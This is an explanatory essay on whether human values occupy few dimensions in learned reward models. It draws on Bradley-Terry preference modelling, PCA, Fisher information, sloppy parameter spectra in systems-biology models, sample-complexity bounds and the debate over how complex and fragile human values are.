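# Are Human Values Low-Dimensional in Learned Models? Sloppiness, Information Geometry and How to Measure It

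## What it means to count the directions in human values

The dimensionality of human values is the number of independent directions that a model needs in order to reproduce what people prefer. The question of how many it needs comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Developers usually show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network to predict the choices, rather than writing values into the system by hand. The network may have billions of adjustable numbers, and it is unclear how many of these numbers, or combinations of them, the human choices determine.

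One reason to expect few directions in human values is that scientific models with dozens of parameters often behave as if only a handful of parameter combinations mattered, a property known as sloppiness. Whether models of human values behave the same way is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because people who discuss it often count different things.

### From a choice to a score

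Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend wants to borrow £500 again and asks for help turning the friend down. Response A is a short message that gives the real reason. Response B is warmer but uses an invented car repair as the excuse. A rater reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is called a preference comparison.

To learn from such records, a model has to turn text into numbers. Language models already represent a text internally as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an embedding. A simplified embedding might have only two entries, one for honesty and one for warmth, although real embeddings don't come with labelled entries like these. In this example, response A gets (3, 1) and response B gets (2, 2).

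A reward model is a network that gives each response a single score. It is usually built by attaching a small linear head to a language model's final internal state, or embedding, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The head is typically a single layer, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) notes. "Linear" means that the head multiplies each entry of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 2 on honesty and 1 on warmth. Response A, with honesty 3 and warmth 1, scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, and response B, with 2 for each, scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6. These weights are parameters, numbers inside the model that training adjusts, often together with all the weights of the language model.

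The Bradley-Terry model then turns two scores into a prediction. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%. The gap of 1 in the loan example gives 73%, and a gap of 9 gives 99.99%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this the predominant approach and work out what it can and cannot recover. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. No set of scores can fit preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). When no scores fit the real comparisons exactly, training still produces the scores whose probabilities come closest to the observed ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. A reward model's account of human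 preference therefore depends on which pairs somebody chose to collect.

### Directions, eigenvalues and principal components

A direction in embedding space is a way of changing several entries together in fixed proportions. The direction (1, 1) adds equal amounts of honesty and warmth. The direction (1, −1) adds honesty and removes an equal amount of warmth, which is exactly how response A differs from response B.

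Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which data vary most. Take four pairs of responses and write down how the first response in each pair differs from the second: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In two of the pairs one response is simply better on both counts. The other two are trade-offs like the loan. PCA starts by averaging the products of the entries, which gives a small table:

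$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 5s are the average squared differences in honesty and in warmth, and the 4s are the average product of the two differences. Multiplying this table by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times as long in the same direction. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again. Directions that a table only scales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors, here 9 and 1, are its eigenvalues. For a table built this way, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. So (1, 1) accounts for nine tenths of the variance, but that doesn't necessarily mean one direction is nearly enough.

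The direction (1, 1) does not help with the loan comparison, because both responses score 4 along it (3 + 1 for A and 2 + 2 for B). A model that keeps only this direction therefore predicts 50% where the full model predicts 73%. On pairs that differ by (3, 3), its predictions match the full model's. Whether the example has one direction or two depends on which pairs the model must predict and whether an error of 23 percentage points is tolerable. A model's effective dimension is the number of directions needed to reproduce a specified set of predictions to a specified accuracy, and it is undefined unless both are specified.

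### Three different counts

Claims that values are low-dimensional refer to at least three quantities. The toy model is just big enough to pull them apart.

One possible count is the number of weight combinations that change value-relevant answers. The head's weights are 2 for honesty and 1 for warmth. If both rise by a half, the loan prediction stays at 73%, because the gap between A and B is still 1. Predictions for pairs where one response is better on both counts were already nearly certain, and they become slightly more so. If the honesty weight instead rises by a half and the warmth weight falls by a half, predictions for these easy pairs stay the same, but the loan prediction rises from 73% to 88%. The model's answers therefore depend almost entirely on one combination of weights, the trade-off between honesty and warmth. This direction came last in the PCA because PCA measured how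 much the responses differ from each other, not how much the answers change when the weights do.

Another quantity is the number of axes along which preferences vary, either between comparisons or between people. A second rater, with a weight of 1 on honesty and 2 on warmth, would score the loan replies 5 and 6 and would choose the invented car repair 73% of the time. Running PCA on the weights of many raters gives a count of the ways in which people disagree. If everyone shared the weights (2, 1), that count would be zero, though the shared values would still involve two considerations. Variation across comparisons needs a separate calculation. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses embeddings to apply PCA to a human preference dataset and treats each eigenvector as a distinct direction of preference.

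Another kind of direction is an activation direction, a direction in a network's internal activity along which some property varies. The head in the example scores every text along the single direction (2, 1). Moving an embedding along (1, −2), which adds one unit of honesty and removes two of warmth, does not change the score. Any reward model with a linear head has exactly one such scoring direction at its last layer, and it would still have only one if human values were far more complex. The earlier layers would represent the added complexity, since they determine where along that direction a response falls. Finding a single activation direction for "good" is therefore compatible with almost any view about how complicated goodness is.

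All three counts depend on the questions asked and the accuracy required. A test about table manners might reveal very few directions of any kind, and adding questions about euthanasia or inheritance could reveal more. Predicting only the majority's choice usually requires fewer directions than predicting the size of the majority.

### Why the number might matter

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct case that the number of directions in human values matters a great deal. It argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels. It explains the inconsistency of human values, which many writers on alignment treat as bad news, as a result of the lossy compression that makes those values learnable. The post carries the label "Confident in the direction,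 not confident in the numbers".

The numbers come from a theorem in robot learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches an expert act and tries to do as well. The expert's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of *k* features, for instance whether a car has just collided or which lane it is in. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ multiplies the reward once for each step of delay, so that γ = 0.99 makes the horizon roughly 100 steps. The learner averages the features over *m* demonstrations and looks for behaviour whose averages match the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward will fall short of the expert's by no more than ε, and for this guarantee it suffices that

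$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The post sets ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, which makes the denominator (0.1 × 0.01)², or one millionth. For *k* = 10, the formula gives 20 million times log 400, or about 120 million demonstrations. For *k* = 1,000, it gives 2 billion times log 40,000, or about 21 billion. The post concludes that humanity is doomed if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, but that a number nearly 200 times smaller leaves some hope.

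The formula matches the original paper, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, mainly because the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that always suffices, and far fewer may be enough. Far fewer were enough in Abbeel and Ng's own experiments. One used a grid world with 64 features, about a tenth of which carried any reward. At the post's settings, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations for 64 features, but the learner came close to the expert after only a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the learner could imitate each of five driving styles from one two-minute demonstration. Abbeel and Ng could judge that result only by eye, because nobody had specified a true reward to check it against.

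The post also misstates the tolerance ε, which is an absolute amount, by describing ε = 0.1 as a 10% shortfall. Rewards of up to 1 per step, discounted at 0.99, can add up to 100, so a shortfall of 0.1 is 0.1% of the range. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which lowers the requirement by a factor of 10,000.

More damaging for the argument is where the factor *k* comes from. Abbeel and Ng's proof makes all the feature averages accurate jointly, as a distance in *k*-dimensional space. Each average must then be more precise by a factor of √*k*, and since precision costs samples in proportion to its square, the total grows with *k*. This step is avoidable. The weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can never exceed the error in the single worst feature average. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound in which *k* appears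 only inside the logarithm, and they believe, citing a conversation with Abbeel, that it holds for the earlier method too. (Their theorem takes the sign of each feature's effect as known. Dropping that assumption roughly doubles *k*, which hardly matters inside a logarithm.) With the other error terms in their theorem at zero, the four cases compare as follows:

| Sufficient number of demonstrations | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
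|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Under the better bound, values with a hundred times as many features need less than twice as many demonstrations, so the number of features largely stops determining whether learning them is tractable.

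Both theorems also assume that the learner already knows which *k* features matter and lacks only their relative importance. That is reasonable for highway driving, but listing the features is arguably most of the problem for human values, and Abbeel and Ng name the automatic construction of features as future work. Their guarantee also covers only performance, so the learner may do as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward.

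Dimension still affects how much data a learner needs. Reward models learn from preference comparisons, and *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies this setting for a reward that is linear in *d* fixed features, typically produced by a language model with its last layer removed. With *n* comparisons, the best achievable worst-case error in the predicted score gaps is proportional to *d*/*n*. If only *k* of the features matter, it falls to *k* log(*d*/*k*)/*n*, even when nobody knows in advance which ones they are. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the learner needs about a twentieth as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

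The post is therefore right about the direction of the effect, at least in this setting, though the saving is modest. The saving comes from having few non-zero embedding entries, not few activation directions. A reward head always uses a single direction, and the data needed to locate it grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in that direction. Yao and colleagues also show that their lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared responses differ, regardless of the embedding's length. If the compared responses never differ in some respect, that respect adds nothing to the difficulty of the task as they measure it, and the model learns nothing about it from the comparisons.

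The evolutionary half of the argument is even weaker. A commenter under the post objected that any effective learning algorithm needs a bias towards simplicity, so a genetic bottleneck may add nothing to the explanation. The commenter also pointed out that a simple reward signal puts no useful limit on the complexity of the values it produces, because a brain also learns from a huge amount of experience. The post proposes testing whether extra comparisons stop improving predictions at some point, which could settle some of this.

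### The view that values are complex and fragile

Yudkowsky takes an older, opposing position in *Complexity of value*, where he holds that no short program specifies what humans want. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake: life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a couple of dozen others. Attempts to reduce one item to another tend to fail. For example, more freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful enough agent that cared only about happiness would produce brains set to maximum happiness and leave freedom out.

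The thesis has three parts: human values contain many independent facts, no elegant principle generates them, and a specification that leaves out a small part of them loses far more than a small part of the worth. The argument for the second part is mostly statistical. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, so any very short formula for value is probably wrong. This is a fair reason to doubt any particular formula, but the argument depends on treating values like random strings. Values have a common origin in evolution and culture, so they may well compress better than random strings do.

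Fragility matters most for counting directions. Yudkowsky imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes. An AI working from 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. His essay *Value is Fragile* describes a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition, which might find one optimal experience and replay it forever. If this is right, a set of directions that accounts for 95% of the variance in human preferences could still leave out the one that matters most.

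Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that the examples carry over to systems that learn from data. In the examples, a person writes down a definition and forgets an item, much as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. A network trained on many pictures of faces also makes errors, but it seldom leaves out the nostrils. Grace adds that a somewhat misaligned AI is a catastrophe mainly if it takes control suddenly and permanently. If people can keep correcting it, she argues, the outcome depends on how fast they do so compared with how fast its influence grows. On this view, the harm from leaving out a piece of human values is something to measure.

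Learning from data can still fail because, as Yudkowsky points out, the labelled examples may never contain the distinction that matters. In the toy model, suppose that every training pair were easy, with one response better by 3 on both honesty and warmth. Weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) would then predict every choice equally well, with the same score gap of 9 each time. PCA on those pairs would find a single direction that accounts for all of the variance. A developer could test the (1, 2) model on any number of further easy pairs and find no fault in it. But in the case of the friend and the £500, the model would give a 27% chance that the rater prefers the honest reply.

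## Sloppiness in scientific models

In the loan example, weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) predicted every easy pair equally well. Biologists and physicists face the same problem when they fit a model with dozens of unknown constants to their measurements and find that very different values fit almost equally well. Such a model can still predict new experiments correctly, because the measurements determine a few combinations of the constants, and the new predictions often depend on mostly the same combinations.

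A model is sloppy when its sensitivities to different combinations of parameters range over many powers of ten and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A single matrix contains all these sensitivities.

### The Fisher information matrix

A model with parameters θ assigns a probability *p*(*x*|θ) to each possible outcome *x*. The Fisher information matrix has one row and one column for each parameter. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, give its entries as

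$$g_{\mu\nu}(\theta)=\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,\frac{\partial \log p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial \log p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_\nu}$$

Each derivative is the proportional change in an outcome's probability when one parameter moves slightly. The formula multiplies two such derivatives and averages the product over all outcomes. A diagonal entry is large if changing one parameter changes the predictions a lot. An off-diagonal entry is large and positive if two parameters change the predictions in similar ways, so that raising one and lowering the other nearly cancels out.

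Many scientific models predict numbers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, which an experimenter then measures with some error. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

$$g_{\mu\nu}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\theta_\nu}$$

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions depend on that combination. A small step of length *s* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the predictions by a total squared amount of λ*s*², in units of the noise. The parameters can therefore move about 1/√λ in that direction before the predictions shift by one standard deviation. To the same approximation, a fit leaves an uncertainty of 1/√λ in that combination. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and directions with small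 ones are called sloppy. If one eigenvalue is a millionth of another, the parameters can move a thousand times as far in its direction for the same change in the predictions.

### Two decaying exponentials

Suppose that a sample contains two radioactive substances and a detector measures only their combined signal,

$$y(t)=e^{-\theta_1 t}+e^{-\theta_2 t}$$

Let the true decay rates be 1 and 1.2, and let an experimenter measure the signal at times 0.5, 1 and 2 with a noise of σ = 1. The derivative of the signal with respect to each rate is −*t*e<sup>−θ*t*</sup>. For the first rate this gives −0.303, −0.368 and −0.271 at the three times, and the squares of these numbers add up to the top left entry of the matrix:

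$$g=\begin{pmatrix}0.301 & 0.243\\ 0.243 & 0.199\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are about 0.498 and 0.0014. The stiff direction is (0.78, 0.63), a weighted sum of the two rates. The sloppy direction is (0.63, −0.78), which raises one rate while lowering the other. A direct calculation of the signal shows the contrast:

| Decay rates | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 (true) | 1.155 | 0.669 | 0.226 |
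| 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.154 | 0.666 | 0.222 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 1.099 | 0.605 | 0.185 |

Making the two rates equal hardly changes the signal, whereas raising both by 0.1 changes it by between 5% and 18%.

A noise of 1 is as large as most of the signal, so the experiment would reveal little about either combination. Reducing the noise to 0.01 multiplies both eigenvalues by 10,000. The uncertainty in the weighted sum is then about 0.014, but the uncertainty in the difference between the rates is still about 0.4, twice the true difference. The experimenter would know the overall speed of decay quite well but could not tell whether the sample contained two substances or one.

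A model can predict some quantities precisely even when the data barely constrain its sloppy direction. With the same noise of 0.01, the three measurements predict a combined signal of 0.388 at time 1.5, with an uncertainty of about 0.008. The uncertainty is small because the combined signal depends mostly on the stiff direction, which is nearly enough to predict the total. The predicted signal from the first substance alone at that time is 0.223, with a larger uncertainty of about 0.06 because it depends heavily on the sloppy direction. Predicting the separate amounts therefore requires both directions.

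Two eigenvalues are too few to show even spacing. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) report that a sum of 48 exponentials does show it. They also give the counterexample of fitting a plane to data, where the eigenvalues are all roughly the same size. Having several parameters therefore doesn't by itself make a model sloppy.

### A signalling model with 48 unknown rates

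The best-studied sloppy model describes a line of rat tumour cells. These cells multiply when they receive one protein, epidermal growth factor (EGF), and turn into nerve-like cells when they receive another, nerve growth factor (NGF). Both signals reach a protein called Erk through a shared network of proteins. Erk is active in a short burst when the cells multiply and for longer when they become nerve-like.

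In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (2004), Brown, Hill and colleagues modelled this network with 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters, most of which nobody had measured precisely. They fitted the model to 68 data points from 14 time series. Some laboratories had used different units, so the fit also needed 11 scale factors, making 59 fitted quantities in total.

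Many other parameter values fitted nearly as well as the best ones, so a single best fit would have been misleading. The researchers instead sampled parameter sets by a random walk that favoured good fits, and kept 704 independent ones. Each set gives a prediction for a new experiment. If these predictions agree, the model gives a definite prediction for that experiment, however much the parameters differ.

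*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports that the 95% confidence intervals of all 48 parameters each spanned more than a factor of 50. About 80% of the eigenvector combinations of these parameters also varied by more than a factor of ten.

A simple case shows how a model can tolerate this. When two proteins bind, one rate describes how fast they join and another how fast they separate. In many situations only the ratio affects the rest of the cell, so doubling both rates has no effect there. The stiff combinations in the full model are similar but involve more rates. The stiffest is roughly a ratio between the rates that switch off two proteins, Ras and Raf, and the rates that switch them on. The analysis identified these proteins from the time series alone, and mutations in them are known to cause disease.

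The sampled models consistently predicted that blocking a protein called PI3K would neither sustain the Erk signal after EGF arrives nor produce nerve-like cells. This surprised the researchers, who had supposed that a side branch of the network through PI3K cuts the signal short. When they blocked PI3K with a drug in real cells, Erk activity stayed brief and the cells did not noticeably change form. The model also agreed with earlier experiments in which another group had disabled Ras or a related protein, Rap1.

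The agreement was qualitative, and the PI3K result was perhaps an easier test than it looks. A smaller model without the PI3K branch fitted the data only slightly worse and made similar predictions, so the existing data already contained most of the information the prediction needed. Predictions from sloppy models normally succeed for this reason. If a new experiment had depended on parameter combinations that the old data constrained poorly, the model's predictions would have been widely scattered.

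Brown and colleagues report that the model stays just as sloppy when they fit it to plentiful, perfect data generated from the model itself, so the sloppiness is not merely a result of fitting 59 quantities to only 68 data points.

Gutenkunst and colleagues also asked what would happen if biologists measured the rates one by one instead of fitting them together. The PI3K prediction involves 24 of the 48 parameters. To match the precision of the collective fit, a laboratory would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured precisely.

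In that scenario, every parameter is better known than after the collective fit, yet the prediction is far worse. The errors left by the collective fit are large, but they compensate for one another because they lie along sloppy directions. When a parameter is measured separately, nothing offsets its remaining error. The important combinations mix many parameters, so ranking the parameters individually does not reveal them. Anyone who searches a network for values one weight at a time could run into the same problem.

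### Seventeen models and no cutoff

To find out whether the signalling model was unusual, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined it together with 16 other models from systems biology. Most came from the online repository BioModels. The models covered subjects such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism, and their parameter counts ranged from about ten to more than two hundred.

For each model, the researchers calculated how the predicted amount of every molecule over time changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. They divided each change by the molecule's maximum amount, squared the result, and averaged over time, over molecules and, where feasible, over all the experimental conditions in the original publication. The second derivatives of this average form a matrix of sensitivities, which is the Fisher information matrix for an ideal experiment that follows every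 molecule continuously and that the model fits perfectly.

All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could typically move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear cutoff between important and unimportant parameter combinations.

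The researchers also calculated that, in most of the models, many parameters would have uncertainties above 100% even with 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%.

Quinn and colleagues show similar spectra for models of particle accelerators, power systems, combustion and the forces between atoms. People who study sloppiness chose these examples, so the examples show that the pattern is widespread but not how often it occurs. They also can't show whether a reward model has it.

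The missing cutoff matters more for the dimensionality of human values than the size of the range does. Some models do have a cutoff. For example, if one chemical reaction is far faster than the rest, its exact speed may not matter, and a wide gap then separates the large eigenvalues from the small ones. Suppose such a model has three eigenvalues near 100 and all the others below one billionth. The number of eigenvalues above 1 is three, and it stays three even if the measurements improve a thousandfold, so three is a fair description of the model's dimensionality.

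A sloppy spectrum does not single out one number of directions in a model, because the count depends on how precise the measurements are. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) report in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that the eigenvalues of the signalling model span more than 16 powers of ten under the original experimental conditions. If 48 eigenvalues were spaced evenly over 16 powers of ten, each would be a little less than half the one before. Making the measurements ten times as precise multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, so each tenfold improvement would lift about six more eigenvalues above a fixed threshold.

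*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes sloppy models as having a low effective dimension, and they often do for a given set of predictions and a given accuracy. A claim that human values have ten directions would also need to specify the predictions and the accuracy, unless somebody found a gap after the tenth eigenvalue. Without a gap, a curve showing how many directions each level of accuracy requires is more informative than a single number.

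### Rescaling the parameters

The eigenvalues also depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of changing a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz, which multiplies the corresponding row and column of the matrix by 1,000 but doesn't change any prediction. In the exponentials example, the larger eigenvalue is about 364 times the smaller, but expressing the second decay rate in thousandths increases that ratio to more than 100 million.

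Changing the parameters can just as easily reduce the ratio to 1. If the two parameters are the stiff and sloppy combinations themselves, and the sloppy one is measured in units 19 times as large, both eigenvalues become 0.498. White and colleagues note that a suitable choice of parameters can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers. On this objection, sloppiness could be an artifact of how the parameters are chosen.

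Gutenkunst and colleagues took derivatives with respect to the logarithm of each parameter so that the choice of units would not affect the result. Changing the units only adds a constant to the logarithm, and the constant drops out of the derivative. They also rewrote the signalling model so that every rate constant and concentration equalled one, and the eigenvalues still spanned about five powers of ten, with roughly even spacing. This is also evidence against the idea that sloppiness merely reflects a mixture of very fast and very slow reactions.

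They also argue that the usual biological parameters are not arbitrary, because evolution and laboratory interventions both act on individual rates and binding strengths. It therefore makes sense to ask how sensitive a cell is to changes in those. This seems right for cells, but it helps less with neural networks. Weights can be negative or zero, which rules out logarithms, and there is no comparable reason to prefer one way of writing them. A more general solution is to measure how widely the predictions can vary, since that width does not depend on how the parameters are written.

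A related weakness is that the matrix describes only small changes. A small step in a sloppy direction has little effect almost by definition, so the limit on how far the parameters can move may come from an effect that the matrix leaves out. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* reports that the matrix greatly overestimated the uncertainty in one prediction of the signalling model, compared with sampling many parameter sets. The paper warns that the matrix may underestimate uncertainty in other cases. The overall pattern still seems to hold for larger changes, at least in this model. Gutenkunst and colleagues cite an earlier principal component analysis of a large sample of its parameter sets, which found the same sloppiness.

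### Sloppy models whose parameters can be measured

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that an experiment can determine a sloppy model's parameters if the eigenvalues are large enough compared with the noise. Sloppiness concerns the ratios between eigenvalues, not their size. In their view, some modellers confused these two properties and concluded that a sloppy model's parameters could never be determined.

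In the exponentials example, reducing the noise from 1 to 0.01 makes every combination of the rates 100 times more certain, but the ratio between the eigenvalues stays at 364. With enough precision, an experimenter could measure both rates to any accuracy, and the model would still be just as sloppy.

Chis and colleagues studied six biochemical models, all sloppy by their criterion that the smallest eigenvalue is at most about a thousandth of the largest. They found that perfect, noiseless data would determine the parameters of all six, at least when the search is restricted to values near the true ones. They then simulated noisy experiments on three of the models, including a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. After they added carefully designed experiments, the average uncertainty in the chain's parameters fell to 4.7% and the worst to 10.5%, although the model was still sloppy.

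Another of their models, a network of six genes, gave a more surprising result. Here the researchers compared experiments designed to reduce the uncertainty in the parameters with experiments designed to reduce sloppiness itself, under the same limit on cost:

| Aim of the design | Smallest eigenvalue ÷ largest | Average uncertainty | Worst uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the weakest direction | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.9% | 57.8% |
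| Reduce sloppiness | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.8% | 80.5% |

The experiments that made the model less sloppy left its parameters less certain. A researcher who wants to know the parameters should therefore calculate their uncertainties directly instead of inferring them from sloppiness.

White and colleagues accept the distinction and sort models into four cases. They count a combination as measurable if its eigenvalue is above about 1, in units of the noise:

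| | All eigenvalues above 1 | Some eigenvalues far below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evenly spread over many powers of ten** | Sloppy, but measurable | Sloppy and not measurable, like the signalling model with its original data |
| **Not evenly spread** | Fitting a plane to good data | A wide gap, as with one very fast reaction |

The critics' logic is right, but they somewhat overstate their opponents' claims. Gutenkunst and colleagues wrote that fits would *often* leave parameters uncertain, and they said explicitly that exhaustive experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce a sloppy spectrum.

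Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design*, studied the 48-parameter signalling model and were optimistic about calibrating even large models. According to White and colleagues, Apgar's group searched more than 160,000 possible experiments, with various doses of the two growth factors and various proteins made scarcer or more abundant. They found five that would together determine every parameter to within 10%. No single experiment was enough, but each left different parameter combinations poorly determined, so the others could constrain them.

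These experiments were simulations, and the search relied on knowing the true parameters in advance. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, chose experiments without that knowledge. They generated noisy data from the model, fitted the parameters to the data, used the fit to choose the next experiment, and repeated the process. After six additional experiments, the calculated parameter uncertainties were all below 10%. On average, about two of the 48 fitted parameters were wrong by more than 10%, and none was wrong by more than 30%.

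This result required much more data. Each simulated experiment measured all 32 molecular species at 100 time points, so the seven experiments, including the initial one, produced 22,400 measurements, about 330 times the original 68. *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, by Transtrum, Sethna and a colleague, had made a similar criticism of the earlier study, attributing part of its improvement to a greatly increased number of effective data points.

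Transtrum and colleagues also doubt that the effort is worthwhile. They compare it to working out the mechanical and electrical properties of water molecules in order to predict how fast a substance diffuses, which can be measured directly. Both simulation studies generated their data from the model they were fitting, but a real cell surely contains mechanisms that the model leaves out. Experiments that probe every sloppy direction may therefore ruin the fit.

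Even so, the simulations show that whether a direction is stiff or sloppy depends on the set of experiments. For human choices, it depends on which comparisons people are given, as the easy pairs in the toy reward model showed. A small eigenvalue might mean that people don't care about a distinction, or that nobody asked them about it.

A sloppy spectrum does not guarantee that a few directions are enough. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, predicts the pattern of faint radiation left over from the early universe. Quinn and colleagues classify it as sloppy, which they find striking because it has so few parameters. But measurements of the radiation are precise enough to determine every parameter well. Even the sloppiest direction makes a difference that astronomers can detect, so they cannot discard it without spoiling the predictions. A reward model could have an equally sloppy spectrum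 and still need every direction, if the choices it had to predict were sensitive enough to the sloppiest ones.

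## The geometry of model predictions and how to remove parameters

Changing the units of a decay rate changes the eigenvalues of the two-exponentials model but not the set of signals it can produce. This set forms a shape whose widths are a better guide than the eigenvalues to how many directions the model needs. The edges of the shape are simpler models, so the geometry also provides a way to remove parameters.

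### The surface of possible predictions

An experimenter who measures the combined signal of two radioactive substances at times 0.5, 1 and 2 gets three numbers, which mark a point in three-dimensional space. Each pair of decay rates predicts one such point. As the rates vary from zero to infinity, these points form a curved surface. This surface is the model manifold, the set of all predictions the model can make, and its coordinates are the model's parameters, here the decay rates. Fitting the model to data means finding the point on the surface closest to the measurements.

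The sheet has three edges. One rate is infinite along the first edge, so that substance has already vanished. One rate is zero along the second, so that substance never decays. The two rates are equal along the third. The sheet folds there because swapping the rates doesn't change the signal, so (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) give the same point. Quinn and colleagues point out that each edge is a model with one fewer parameter.

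Distance on the surface measures how easily data could tell two sets of predictions apart, in standard deviations of the noise. The squared length of a small step is

$$ds^2=\sum_{\mu,\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\,d\theta_\mu\,d\theta_\nu$$

where *g* is the Fisher information matrix, and adding up small steps gives the length of any path. Suppose someone starts expressing a rate in thousandths. Every change in that rate becomes a number 1,000 times as large, but the derivatives in *g* become 1,000 times as small, so the length stays the same. *A geometrical perspective on parametric psychometric models* (2024) applies the same result to models of how people answer test questions. With Gaussian noise, the length is just the ordinary length of the path through the space of predictions, divided by σ.

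### Widths and hyperribbons

A geodesic is the shortest route between nearby points on a curved surface, as a straight line is on a flat one. To measure the widths of a model manifold, researchers start a geodesic at the best fit in the direction of each eigenvector of the Fisher matrix and follow it both ways until it reaches an edge.

For the exponentials with rates of 1 and 1.2 and noise σ = 1, following the sloppy direction one way brings the two rates together, and the path reaches the fold after a distance of only 0.003. Following it the other way makes the slow decay slower and the fast one faster, until the faster-decaying substance disappears at a distance of about 0.43. The whole sheet is much longer, with a distance of 3.5 between its two farthest corners, one where both substances vanish immediately and one where neither ever decays.

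The contrast grows with more parameters. An ordinary ribbon might be a metre long, a centimetre across and a fraction of a millimetre thick. A hyperribbon continues this pattern through many dimensions, with each width smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Quinn and colleagues show such widths for a range of models, from epidemics to a neural network, and in many of these models the widths span several powers of ten.

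The lengths do not depend on the units, but the launch directions do, because they come from eigenvectors that change with the units. If a modeller rescales the exponentials until both eigenvalues are 0.498, no direction is the sloppiest, so the procedure has no clear starting direction. The usual remedy is to take logarithms of the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues report that the square roots of the eigenvalues then approximate the widths well. In this example the approximation fails because the starting point is so close to the fold. The smaller square root is about 0.04, while the width is 0.43.

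### Why smooth predictions make thin surfaces

Hyperribbons are common partly because many models predict something that varies smoothly as the experimenter changes a control, such as time. Quinn and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Let the prediction be a Taylor series in the control,

$$y(t)=a_0+a_1t+a_2t^2+\dots$$

with every coefficient between −1 and 1 whatever the parameters are, and let *t* stay between −*T* and *T*, with *T* below 1. Keeping only the first *N* terms leaves an error of at most

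$$T^N+T^{N+1}+\dots=\frac{T^N}{1-T}$$

For *T* = 0.5 and *N* = 10, the bound is 0.00098/0.5, or about 0.002. The prediction can be as large as 2, so ten numbers describe, to within a thousandth of that maximum, any curve the model can produce. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound.

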